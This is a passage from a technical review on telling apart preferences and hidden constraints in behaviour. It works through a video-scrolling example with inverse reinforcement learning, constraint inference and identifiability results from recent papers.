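The average effect of likes also varies across datasets. *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression* (Mirea, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users in three datasets. In the first, likes on one day predicted more posting the next day. In the second, the effect was no longer significant after the researchers compared each person only with themselves and controlled for the previous day's posts. In the third, it was negative. The more consistent finding was that likes reinforced posting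 more strongly in people with depression, although the differences were small. Mirea and colleagues suggest that likes may be worth more to people who get less approval offline. If so, a strong response to likes reflects a real need rather than a failure of control.

All these studies concern posting, which takes effort and brings a countable reward. Turner and colleagues say that their model could also describe scrolling, but people don't receive likes for watching a video, so a researcher would first have to decide what the reward is. The habit process in their model also differs from system 1, which responds to how appealing each item is. Evidence that posting is partly habitual makes a two-system account of scrolling more plausible, but it doesn't give an estimate of *p*.

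### A divided user facing a recommender

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that *p* and *q* stay fixed during a session, whereas a real feed adapts to the user and the user adapts to the feed. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulate both sides. Their user values each action as

Q = *b*Q_MB + (1 − *b*)Q_MF

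where Q_MB comes from planning ahead with a model of the world, Q_MF comes from trial and error, and *b* sets the balance between them. Livella and colleagues treat trial-and-error learning as the habitual part of the user. Turner and colleagues put the same kind of learning on the other side, as the flexible alternative to habit. The two papers therefore agree that two processes drive behaviour but disagree about where the boundary lies.

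The simulated user moves between healthy, neutral and social-media states. A short visit to the feed has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a long one, and long visits can lead to harmful after-effects. Livella and colleagues ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When the recommender maximised engagement, users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up choosing short-term rewards over their long-term interests. Users for whom little content was addictive gradually left the platform. Few users of either type settled into moderate use.

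The recommender then gained a second module, which earned a point when the user avoided content and lost one when use was prolonged. This reduced addictive behaviour, but many users eventually left altogether. Moderate use became more stable when both modules learned from every interaction, with 16 types of content as well as with 4. Some users still became addicted under difficult conditions.

The simulation shows that a recommender can in principle support moderate use by a user whose impulses conflict with their considered preferences. The researchers decided in advance which states were healthy and how much harm long sessions did, so the simulation doesn't show how to recognise such a user. On a real platform, the second module would also push away someone who was spending a free evening exactly as they wanted.

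The user could instead try to train the platform. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and whose system 1 decides for how long. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a more rewarding one for four. To make the rewarding video the better choice for a platform that maximises watch time, the person must refuse the tempting one more than 60 per cent of the time. Each refusal gives up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later, so only people who plan far enough ahead will find it worthwhile. Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to register disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead they need to plan. Without such a signal, people with the least foresight are the least able to improve their feed, although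 they may need it most.

### Which self should count

Kleinberg and colleagues take system 2's preferences to be the person's "actual" preferences. This is a normative assumption, and the numbers depend heavily on it. For the person with *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.8, utility is 6 because the four extra items count as worthless. If system 1's enjoyment counts and is worth *e* per extra item, utility becomes 6 + 4*e*. At *e* = 1, the extra items leave the person no better or worse off. At *e* = 2, utility is 14, the same as for the person who wanted all 14 items.

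There are good reasons to favour system 2's preferences. System 2 considers the whole evening and the next day, while system 1 responds to one video at a time. It is also the part of the person that makes plans and can ask for help keeping to them. *Compass* (2026) builds on this view with a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people to reflect while they scroll and adjusts the feed to the preferences they express. Other ways to learn system 2's preferences include surveys, commitment devices and return visits. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses return visits to separate utility from engagement.

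The case for system 1 is that its pleasures are real. Someone who laughs at forty videos has enjoyed them, even if they had planned to do something else. Considered preferences can also be wrong about what a person will enjoy, or reflect what they think a better person would want. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) recall that one of them ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD rental and returned it unwatched four months later. They use the story to show that recommending worthwhile films isn't enough to get people to watch them. It could equally show that the customer didn't want to watch that film on an ordinary evening after work.

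Anwar and colleagues model a single person, rather than two selves, who chooses according to a weighted sum of each item's "enrichment" and "temptation" values. Enrichment can stand for long-term benefit, stated preference or anything else the person truly wants to maximise. This flexibility makes the model easier to accept, but its objective is still to maximise enrichment alone, so satisfying a temptation counts for nothing in itself. To estimate the two values from data, Anwar and colleagues also assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose it. That is plausible, but someone may also give a high rating to a film they feel they ought to have liked.

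The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the whole approach of removing supposed errors from people's choices to find the preferences underneath. They argue that it treats each person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell that stops the agent from getting what it wants, and that psychology doesn't explain how this agent thinks. System 2 is open to the same objection, because the model describes how impulse interferes with it but takes its rationality and authority for granted.

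*The econ within or the econ above* replies that purifying preferences doesn't require an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how they formed. If someone resolves every morning to watch for ten minutes but watches for two hours every night, their attitudes don't fit together, and an observer can say so without assuming a rational self inside them. But the person could remove the conflict by scrolling less or by giving up the resolution, and consistency alone gives no reason to choose one over the other.

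## Treating the behaviour as a response to hidden constraints

A person who breaks the same resolution every night may be choosing sensibly from fewer options than the observer assumes, like the shopper who noticed only one pack of peanuts. Suppose the scroller is sometimes waiting for a message that will arrive in the same app and needs an answer. They can't leave while they wait, so they watch videos. If 80 of the 90 continuations happened during such waits, the person was free to choose only 20 times and stopped 10 of those times. The preference gap is then ln(10/10) = 0, instead of ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20. If 85 of the continuations happened during waits, the gap is ln(5/10) ≈ −0.69, which means the person prefers to stop.

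### Hard limits, budgets and penalties

Researchers describe such a person with a constrained MDP, which adds a cost function *c* and a budget ε to the ordinary model. The person maximises

E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(s_t, a_t)] ≤ ε

Because costs are never negative, a person with a budget of ε = 0 never does anything that carries a cost, and the constraint is hard. If ε is above zero, the person may take costly actions as long as the expected total cost stays within the budget. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint. The term can also suggest a different model, in which the person maximises *r* − λ*c*, where λ is a fixed penalty per unit of cost, with no limit on the total.

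People who stay up watching videos can face different kinds of constraint on how much sleep they lose. One person's household internet goes off at midnight, which is a hard limit. Another allows themselves to lose 30 minutes a night on average, so they can stay up two hours late one night in four. A third weighs each lost minute of sleep against their enjoyment of the videos at a fixed rate. If the videos improve, only the third person loses more sleep on average.

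Some constraints on a scroller are facts about the world. At one in the morning friends are asleep and the gym is closed, which lowers *w*, the value of the best use of the time outside the app. An observer who assumes the scroller could have spent the time with friends, worth 3, will infer from a gap of 2.20 that a video is worth 5.20. But if the only real alternative was lying awake, worth 0, the video is worth 2.20.

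The lack of a natural stopping point is harder to classify because it involves both the app and the person. The feed has no last video, but anyone can still close the app. Only someone who doesn't think of leaving without a cue loses that option. The impulsive system in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has the same effect.

A duty to answer messages may come from an employer who requires quick replies, or from the person's own feeling that it would be rude not to send them. That feeling is close to a preference, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) describes preferences as constraints that people impose on themselves. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) likewise treats a road's speed limit and the power of a car's engine as the same kind of object. This does no harm when predicting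 a law-abiding driver, but a driver in an emergency can break the speed limit while still being limited by the engine's power.

### Inferring a constraint from options nobody takes

Ordinary IRL infers a reward from behaviour, assuming the available options are known. Scobee and Sastry instead take the reward as given and infer which options are missing. The reward can come from a simple description of the task, such as minimising travel time, or from ordinary IRL on behaviour recorded when the constraint was absent.

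Constraints can be inferred under the maximum entropy IRL assumption that the probability of a trajectory ξ is exp(R(ξ))/Z, with β absorbed into the reward. Z is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory the person could take. A constraint removes trajectories from this sum, which lowers Z and makes each remaining trajectory more likely. The best single constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the person did.

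Suppose someone can walk home through the park in 10 minutes, along the main road in 15 or by the canal in 30. The known reward is −1 for every five minutes, so the routes are worth −2, −3 and −6. On ten recorded walks, the person took the main road every time.

| Constraint | Park | Main road | Canal | Probability of the ten walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.721 | 0.265 | 0.013 | 0.0000017 |
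| Canal closed | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 | 0.0000020 |
| Park closed | 0 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.62 |
| Both closed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Closing the park makes the walks about 350,000 times more likely, so the algorithm adds that constraint first. It then recalculates the probabilities and considers another. Without a stopping rule, it would forbid everything the person hadn't done, since that always fits best. Scobee and Sastry therefore measure the mismatch between the model and the recorded behaviour (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and stop when another constraint would reduce it by less than a threshold. They used 0.1 for their main results. Closing the park reduces the mismatch by 1.28, but closing the canal as well would reduce it by only another 0.05, so the algorithm leaves the canal open. The canal path may still be closed, but the person would hardly ever choose it even if it were open, so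 their avoiding it is little evidence either way. In a simulated 9 by 9 grid, the method missed a forbidden diagonal move for this reason.

Scobee and Sastry also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor. They first inferred a reward from people crossing the empty room, then divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked for squares that people unexpectedly avoided. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's squares, but these were enough to make visits to the rest unlikely. It also marked three clear squares.

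The method rules out any constraint that is violated even once in the data. Because the scroller stops ten times, the algorithm cannot conclude from the two-state model that they are unable to stop. To infer a constraint, the observer would have to record when the person was waiting for a message and find that they never stopped during a wait. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) relaxes this rule by looking for limits that people keep to on average per episode, which would suit someone with a weekly allowance of late nights.

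### Inverse constrained reinforcement learning

Checking every possible constraint in turn is impractical when states are continuous, as they are for a robot's joints. Anwar, Malik and colleagues instead used a neural network that estimates whether each action in each state is allowed. Their algorithm, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), repeatedly trains a policy to earn as much of the known reward as it can under the current constraint, then compares that policy with the expert's behaviour. When the policy does something the expert doesn't, training lowers the network's estimate that it is allowed. An extra term in the training objective favours constraints that forbid as little as possible.

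Their main experiments used simulated robots. One, a four-legged robot called Ant, earns reward for moving away from its starting point and moves more easily backwards. The researchers forbade all positions more than three units behind the start, and trained an expert that obeyed this rule. The learner received the expert's trajectories and the reward, but not the rule. ICRL matched the expert's performance, as did a variant of a standard imitation method that also received the reward. A simple classifier trained to tell expert trajectories from unconstrained ones did much worse.

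The researchers then gave the constraint learned from Ant to two other robots: an Ant with two of its legs disabled, and a simpler robot rewarded for moving in a circle. Only the robots using ICRL's constraint performed as well as an expert. Those using the other two methods' constraints never broke the rule, but they received even less reward than robots trained with no constraint, probably because the learned constraints forbade far too much. The absence of violations is therefore weak evidence that an inferred constraint is right. Similarly, if an observer concluded that the scroller could do nothing but scroll, a long session of scrolling would never contradict that conclusion.

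Training a policy under a partly learned constraint can violate the real one, which is dangerous outside a simulator. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use only demonstrations that satisfy the constraint. They learn how the system moves near those demonstrations, then generate nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward. Since the expert didn't take them despite the higher reward, the method treats them as examples of forbidden behaviour. It also applies a condition from optimisation theory: if a small change to the expert's path would raise the reward, some constraint must be blocking that change. In simulated control tasks, the method recovered constraints more accurately than existing methods that learn from fixed data, and produced safer behaviour.

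Other recent work varies what the expert is asked to do. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) adopts a formulation in which several tasks have different known rewards but share one unknown constraint. If the expert avoids a place in every task, it is more likely to be forbidden than merely inconvenient to reach. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) aims to learn constraints from fewer demonstrations, and includes tests on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm.

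### Whether a penalty would do as well

An observer could instead explain the avoided states with a penalty in the reward. Liu and colleagues object that penalties and constraints carry over differently to new situations. In their example, the best path to a goal gives a reward of 10 but passes through a state that the second-best path, with a reward of 9, avoids. The expert always takes the second path. The observer can infer either that the state is off limits or that passing through it carries a penalty of more than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for example, the first path is worth 8.5, which is less than 9, so both explanations fit the expert's behaviour.

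Suppose that in a new environment the second path earns only 8. An agent with the constraint still takes it. An agent with the penalty goes through the forbidden state instead, because that path is worth 8.5. If the forbidden state contains a lion, as in an illustration by Anwar, Malik and colleagues, then a penalty of 1.5 was the wrong description from the start.

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the penalty. ICRL searches for a cost function, a multiplier λ that sets how heavily to weigh it, and a policy. If the set of possible cost functions includes every positive multiple of each function *c*, searching separately for λ is redundant because λ*c* is already in the set. Without that search, the problem is ordinary IRL with part of the reward known.

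Hugessen and colleagues compared IRL with ICRL on five simulated robots. A basic version of IRL generally broke the constraints less often than an existing implementation of ICRL and earned at least as much reward before the first violation. With some changes to stabilise training, IRL did significantly better on most measures. It also performed as well as ICRL when 20, 50 or 80 per cent of one robot's demonstrations broke the constraint. The results varied considerably between training runs, and the two approaches used different algorithms to train their policies, so the researchers don't claim that IRL is always better. But the comparison is good evidence that ICRL's added complexity isn't needed to reproduce safe behaviour in the original environment.

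The evidence suggests that constraints transfer to new environments better than penalties do. In *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) learned both in four small grids, then moved them to versions with larger rewards at the goal and more random movement. The penalties led to unsafe routes, whereas the constraints kept the agent safe and let it earn about as much reward as an expert. Constraints with a budget above zero give weaker protection, because the new environment can change the agent's expected cost. They also prove that the upper bound on the number of samples needed is smaller for penalties than for constraints, by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 when γ = 0.9.

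Hugessen and colleagues answer the path example by proposing to learn the penalty with ordinary IRL, then treat it as a constraint in the new environment, with a new multiplier. The grid experiments transferred the penalties unchanged, so they don't test this proposal. Liu and colleagues reply that finding the right multiplier still means solving the constrained problem. The two sides therefore disagree more about when to do the extra work than about what is safe. The proposal also requires somebody to decide that the learned term represents a limit rather than a dislike. If a platform made its videos duller to encourage people to leave, someone with a strong dislike of missing messages might go, while someone who had to wait would stay and be bored.

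Constraints don't always transfer well either. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that these methods recover both the states that violate a constraint and the states from which a violation is unavoidable. The second group depends on how the system moves. Someone who must be asleep by midnight and knows they can't stop using the app once they open it may never open it after eleven. An observer would learn a ban on opening it after eleven, which would be needlessly strict for an app that closed itself after ten minutes.

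### Why the reward has to be known

Most of these methods must be given the reward in advance. Liu and colleagues explain that researchers assume a known reward because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. If the walker avoids the park because they hate it, the algorithm will still infer that the park is closed. Some methods infer rewards and constraints together, but they need further assumptions to tell the two apart.

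Anwar, Malik and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing that", and that the first part is usually easy to write down. This is reasonable for a robot that has to move forwards, but much less so for an evening at home, where the observer mainly wants to find out the value of the videos.

Whether the method infers a constraint can depend entirely on the reward it assumes. The scroller made 80 choices while waiting and continued every time. Suppose an observer works from these choices alone. If the observer assumes that continuing and stopping are equally good, a person free to stop would produce this record about once in 10²⁴ attempts, so the method infers a constraint. If the observer assumes that continuing is better by 5, a free person would produce it 58 per cent of the time, so no constraint is needed to explain it. The approach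 of Zhang and colleagues has the same problem, because it infers that a better option was forbidden if the expert passed it up. If someone could have gone to bed and regrets not doing so, this approach would attribute their mistake to a constraint that didn't exist.

The experiment with the obstacle suggests a more careful procedure. An observer could infer the reward from evenings when no message was due, then see what changes on evenings when one was. This works only if the person values the videos equally on both kinds of evening, but someone waiting for bad news may also want the distraction.

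## When constraints and preferences produce the same behaviour

An observer who doesn't know when messages were due sees only the totals, 90 continuations and 10 stops. The table compares three hypothetical people with this log. The first could have stopped on any of the 100 occasions, while the second had no real chance to stop on 80 of them, and the third on 85.

| Forced choices | Free continuations | Free stops | Preference gap | Margin of error | Continuing if always free to stop |
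|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 2.20 | 1.6 to 2.8 | 90% |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −0.9 to 0.9 | 50% |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | −0.69 | −1.7 to 0.3 | 33% |

If they could always stop, the three people would watch an average of 10, 2 and 1.5 videos per session. The margins of error are based only on the free choices. The last row has only 15 of these, so its range includes zero, and even an observer who knew that the other 85 choices were forced couldn't be sure that the person prefers to stop. A longer log would narrow every range but wouldn't show which row is correct.

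*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that a learned reward can reflect constraints as well as preferences when the model leaves out part of the state. Here the missing part is whether the person was waiting for a message.

### A limit works like a price

The waits are hard limits that come and go. People also live under limits on their average behaviour, such as a weekly allowance of late nights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what an observer who knows these limits can infer about the reward.

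Their analysis replaces the policy with an occupancy measure, the share of discounted time that a person spends in each state taking each action:

μ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(s_t = *s*, a_t = *a*)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. For the scroller with γ = 0.9, the shares of discounted time are about 0.474 for watching the next video, 0.053 for stopping, and 0.474 for being out of the app. Dividing the share for watching by the total for the app (0.474 + 0.053) gives back the 0.9 probability of continuing, so the occupancy measure contains the same information as the policy.

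It is useful because total reward and total cost are both simple weighted sums of these shares. The person's problem becomes

maximise Σ r(*s*, *a*)μ(*s*, *a*) − f(μ) subject to Σ c(*s*, *a*)μ(*s*, *a*) ≤ (1 − γ)ε

where *c* is the constraint cost, ε is the budget and *f* is a regularisation term. In maximum causal entropy IRL, *f* is the negative of the entropy of the person's choices, so subtracting it rewards variety. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if *f* is strictly convex, which guarantees a single best policy, there is a number λ* ≥ 0 for which

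best policy for *r* under the limit = best policy for *r* − λ*c without the limit

A person with a limit therefore behaves exactly like a person who has no limit but incurs a penalty of λ* for each unit of the limited quantity. If the limit makes no difference to the first person, λ* is zero. Otherwise, λ* is the penalty that makes the second person use exactly as much as the limit allows.

Suppose a video is worth *v* = 0.5 to someone, the alternative is worth 0, and they limit themselves to an average of 4.74 discounted videos per session, the amount in the scroller's log. They would like to watch more, so they reach the limit. A penalty of 0.375 per video would have the same effect. It would lower the value of a video to 0.125, and someone with that reward and no limit continues with probability 0.9. Maximum causal entropy IRL returned 0.125 for the scroller. Without the limit, the person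 who values a video at 0.5 would continue with probability 0.994 and watch an average of about 158 videos per session.

The equivalence requires some policy that stays strictly within the budget, which a complete ban doesn't allow. Under the Boltzmann rule, any finite penalty leaves the banned action some probability. The equivalence also fails without the regularisation. Suppose someone with no taste for variety gets 0 from one action and 1 from another, and may take the better action at most three quarters of the time. They will take it exactly that often. The matching penalty on the better action is 1, which makes both actions worth 0. Someone facing that penalty instead of the limit has no reason to choose any particular mixture, and might take the better action every time.

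### Why the inferred preference becomes a bound

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the consequence with a single choice between two actions. The true rewards are 0 and 2, and an unconstrained person would take the second action with probability e²/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.88. A cap prevents them from taking it more than three quarters of the time, so they take it exactly that often. An observer who ignores the cap infers a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, a little over half the true gap of 2.

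An observer who knows about the cap does better, but still can't recover the gap of 2. If the gap were below 1.10, the person would choose the second action less than three quarters of the time and the cap wouldn't matter. If it were 1.5, 2 or 20, they would choose it as often as the cap allows. The data are compatible with every gap of at least 1.10, and more observations of the same person under the same cap can't narrow the range.

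The direction of the bound depends on which action the limit restricts. If a household rule keeps the scroller from continuing more than 90 per cent of the time, and they always go up to that limit, the gap is at least 2.20. If a duty to stay reachable lets them leave after at most one video in ten, the gap is at most 2.20, and a gap of −5 fits the behaviour equally well. With that gap, they would leave after almost every video if they could. An observer who suspects a limit but doesn't know which action it restricts can't rule out any value of the gap.

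An average limit like this makes preferences harder to infer than the waits do. Once the observer learns that 80 choices were forced, the remaining 20 can be used to estimate the gap. But even if the observer learns the exact size of the scroller's cap, every gap on one side of 2.20 is still possible, because the cap affects all the choices and none of them shows what the person would do without it.

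### Every reward that fits

For problems with many states, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe the whole set of rewards that could explain the behaviour. With entropy regularisation and β = 1, a reward fits exactly when it has the form

r(*s*, *a*) = ln π(*a*|*s*) + [η(*s*) − γE η(*s′*)] + Σ λᵢcᵢ(*s*, *a*), with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The first term comes directly from the observed policy π. The bracket is potential shaping, where η can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The sum adds any non-negative multiple of the cost of each limit the person has reached, and nothing for limits the person stays below.

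For the scroller without limits, the first term is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.105 for continuing and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.303 for stopping. Setting η to 2.303 in the app and 0 outside it gives rewards of 0.125 for continuing and 0 for stopping, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Setting η to 0 everywhere leaves −0.105 and −2.303, the rewards of someone who slightly dislikes each video but dislikes stopping much more. A person with either pair of rewards continues nine times out of ten. If the person also has an allowance of videos and uses it all, the observer can add any positive amount to the reward for continuing in either case.

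Without constraints, the potential-shaping term is the only ambiguity, a result that Cao and colleagues had already proved for entropy regularisation. In a 2026 paper on how fast IRL learns, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended it from finite lists of states and actions to much more general ones, including continuous ones. But the result depends on the noise model. With other kinds of regularisation, a person may never take some actions, and the observer can then lower the rewards of those actions as far as they like without changing the predicted behaviour. The general formula has a fourth term for this:

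compatible rewards = ∂f(μ) + U + C(μ) + E(μ)

Here ∂f(μ) generalises the ln π term, U contains the potential-shaping terms, C(μ) contains the penalties for the limits reached, and E(μ) contains the reward reductions for actions never taken. In the same two-action example without a cap, replacing entropy with a quadratic term makes the person take the better action every time. Nothing constrains the person, yet the observer learns only that the gap is at least 1. Part of the apparent precision of 2.20 therefore comes from assuming that everyone sometimes takes every action.

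### Predicting behaviour under new limits

While the allowance is in force, *v* = 0.125 and *v* = 0.5 both predict a 0.9 probability of continuing. After it ends, *v* = 0.125 predicts an average session of 10 videos, and *v* = 0.5 predicts 158.

Changes in how the app works cause the same problem, even without limits. Suppose the app starts closing itself after half of all videos. The person who mildly enjoys the feed, with rewards of 0.125 and 0, now gains less from continuing and does so with probability 0.64. The person who hates tearing themselves away, with rewards of −0.105 and −2.303, still continues with probability 0.9, because the app may now close before they have to go through the unpleasant moment of leaving.

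Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove how much an observer must know to avoid such disagreements. Predictions carry over to all small changes in the transition probabilities, and to every possible size of budget, if and only if

every compatible reward = true reward + a constant

The constant must be the same for every state and action. This is demanding because potential shaping lets the observer choose one number for each state, so if there are at least two states and the reward is unrestricted, more than a constant is always left undetermined. The proof constructs two slightly different environments in which only rewards that differ by a constant make the same predictions.

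The observer can meet the condition by assuming more about the reward in advance. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Put the features in the columns of a matrix Φ. Put the potential-shaping directions and the constraint costs in the columns of another matrix Ξ. The observer can recover the reward exactly if

rank [Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. The equation therefore holds only if no combination of features can equal a mixture of potential shaping and constraint costs.

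The scroller's log passes this test if the only feature is "videos watched" and there are no limits. It fails if the person also has an allowance of videos, because the columns for videos watched and allowance used are then identical. If the allowance covers only videos after 11 pm, the log passes again, because earlier videos earn the same reward without using up the allowance. That works only if the person enjoys a video equally at 9 pm and at midnight, which the observer may have wanted to find out.

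### A test in a small grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the theory in a simulated grid of 36 cells. Moves went in the chosen direction 90 per cent of the time and to a random neighbouring cell otherwise. Two cells gave a reward of 0.5, and the demonstrator could spend at most 2 per cent of discounted time in each of two rectangular areas. They compared constrained IRL, which took these limits into account, with ordinary IRL, which didn't. Each method used either 20 features, one for each cell on the edge of the grid, or 36, one for every cell. Only the 20-feature set passed the rank test.

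The researchers gave each method the demonstrator's exact occupancy measure, so there was no sampling error. The table shows how much worse the resulting policy performed than the best one, first under the original constraints and then with them removed.

| Method | Loss under the original limits | Loss after lifting the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained IRL, 20 features | less than 10⁻¹⁴ | less than 10⁻¹² |
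| Constrained IRL, 36 features | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0017 |
| Ordinary IRL, 20 features | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary IRL, 36 features | 0.010 | 0.59 |

Extra features helped ordinary IRL fit the original behaviour by letting it lower the rewards of cells in the restricted areas. Those rewards stayed low after the constraints were removed, which made its predictions much worse. A loss of 0.59 exceeds the reward of the best cell, which is possible because the score also counts the entropy of the choices. Constrained IRL with 36 features lost very little, although the theory doesn't guarantee the same result elsewhere.

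This is good evidence that a better fit to constrained behaviour can come with a worse estimate of the reward. It is weaker evidence that constrained IRL solves the scroller's problem, because the method was given the location and size of the limits, which an observer with only the app's log does not have.

More demonstrations help a learned policy perform well under the observed limits. For rewards with *d* features and bounded weights, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that (32R²/δ²) ln(2*d*/*p*) sufficiently long trajectories are enough to bring the policy's loss under those limits below δ, except with probability *p*, where R is the largest feature value. With R = 1, 20 features, a target loss of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, that is about 21,400 trajectories. But a reward that meets this guarantee may still lead to wrong predictions of what the person would do without the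 limits.

An observer may not need predictions for every possible change. Yue and colleagues studied how well an inferred constraint, rather than a reward, carries over to one particular new environment. Their bound on the loss depends on how well the inferred cost works with the new rewards and on how much the transition probabilities differ between the two environments. It requires the true constraint to be the same in both environments and the person to visit every permitted state with some minimum frequency. The scroller, for example, would have to try the alternatives to the app often enough for an observer to learn about them.

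### Inferring rewards and constraints together

Like most researchers who infer constraints, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) still assume that the reward is known in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* suggests that inferring rewards and constraints together will require a rule for preferring some combinations of the two to others.

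Liu and colleagues review several attempts at joint inference, each with its own rule. Park and colleagues split each trajectory into segments and give each segment a single goal and its own forbidden states. Liu and Zhu search for a reward and, for each candidate, the constraint that goes best with it. To make that constraint unique, they assume that the reward and the constraint are both weighted sums of known features. Jang and colleagues infer one overall reward, attribute as much of it as possible to features that describe the task, and treat the remainder as the constraint.

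These rules are reasonable when the task is clear. A robot arm that has to put a cup on a shelf has an obvious goal, so a detour probably reflects something it must avoid. The scroller's goal is less clear, so the choice of task features determines the answer. If "enjoying videos" is a task feature and "waiting for a message" isn't, Jang and colleagues' method will explain as much of the scrolling as it can by enjoyment.

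Data from several people can reduce the need for such rules. If people who want different things all avoid the same place, dislike becomes a less plausible explanation. Lindner and colleagues' method, which Liu and colleagues also describe, does not require rewards. It treats any mixture of the demonstrators' average behaviour as safe and everything else as forbidden. If one person averages 5 videos per session and another averages 20, the method permits any average in between and forbids an average of 25. The rule is a cautious one for a robot, but it describes people poorly because there may be nothing preventing either person from averaging 25.

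Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer different preferences and shared hard constraints from a mixed set of trajectories, without knowing who produced which. Their algorithm, MOCI, starts with a guess at the preferences of each type of person and repeats three steps:

1. It calculates the probability that each trajectory came from each type.
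2. It updates each type's preferences by maximum entropy IRL, giving more weight to the trajectories that probably came from that type.
3. It forbids unvisited states one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's method does, but judges each by the trajectories of all types together.

The main demonstration used ten trajectories from simulated walkers who liked grass and ten from walkers who liked rocks. Neither type could cross water. MOCI recovered both preferences and marked the water as forbidden. On a 5 by 5 grid, its mean squared error for the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single, known reward.

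The improvement is large, but a further test by Shah and colleagues suggests that separating the two types contributed little to it. They ran MOCI 50 times with two types and 50 times with one. The error was 0.023 with two types and 0.027 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. Allowing two types reliably improved the fit to the trajectories, but only slightly.

MOCI also marked some ordinary tiles as forbidden because no walker had happened to visit them. The researchers call the threshold for adding a constraint perhaps the most critical setting, because if it is too low, the algorithm treats a tile that the walkers merely disliked as a wall. Whether a tile counts as disliked or forbidden therefore depends partly on the threshold someone chooses. MOCI forbade water and also gave it a negative reward for both types. But once water is forbidden, no permitted path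 crosses it, so its reward doesn't affect the likelihood of the data, which would be the same if the walkers loved water.

MOCI assumes that everyone faces the same hard constraints. Shah and colleagues hope to apply it to cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but differ in how they weigh longer survival against side effects. This is a promising case because doctors can often state the limits independently. The assumption fits users of a video app less well, since one may be waiting for a message and another may have nowhere else to go.

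### Changes that would separate the two

The most direct way to separate a constraint from a preference is to change one and hold the other fixed. In the two-action example with true rewards of 0 and 2, suppose the observer raises the cap from 0.75. The person takes the second action 80 per cent of the time at a cap of 0.80 and 85 per cent at 0.85. At 0.90 they stop at 88 per cent, the rate they would choose without a cap, and the observer can calculate the reward gap of 2. Someone with no cap and a true gap of 1.10 would have stayed at 75 per cent throughout, so a change in behaviour when the limit moves is evidence that the limit was constraining it.

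Making the videos worse would also separate the three people with 0, 80 and 85 forced choices. If each video loses 1 unit of value, the first person's stopping rate rises from 10 to 23 per cent, the second's to 15 per cent and the third's to 13 per cent. The rise is smaller for people who are forced to continue more often, because they have fewer chances to react. Telling 15 from 13 per cent reliably would take a few thousand choices, and the observer would have to know how much value the videos had lost. The observer wouldn't need to know the size of the loss if the feed were so dull that nobody would choose it. Every free choice would then be a stop, so the stopping rate would equal the proportion of choices that were free, which is 100, 20 and 15 per cent for the three people.

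An observer learns more about the reward when the constraint changes, and more about the constraint when the reward changes. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the second kind of change, drawing on several tasks that have different known rewards but share one constraint. For the scroller, the equivalent would be several evenings with different known attractions and the same duty to answer messages.

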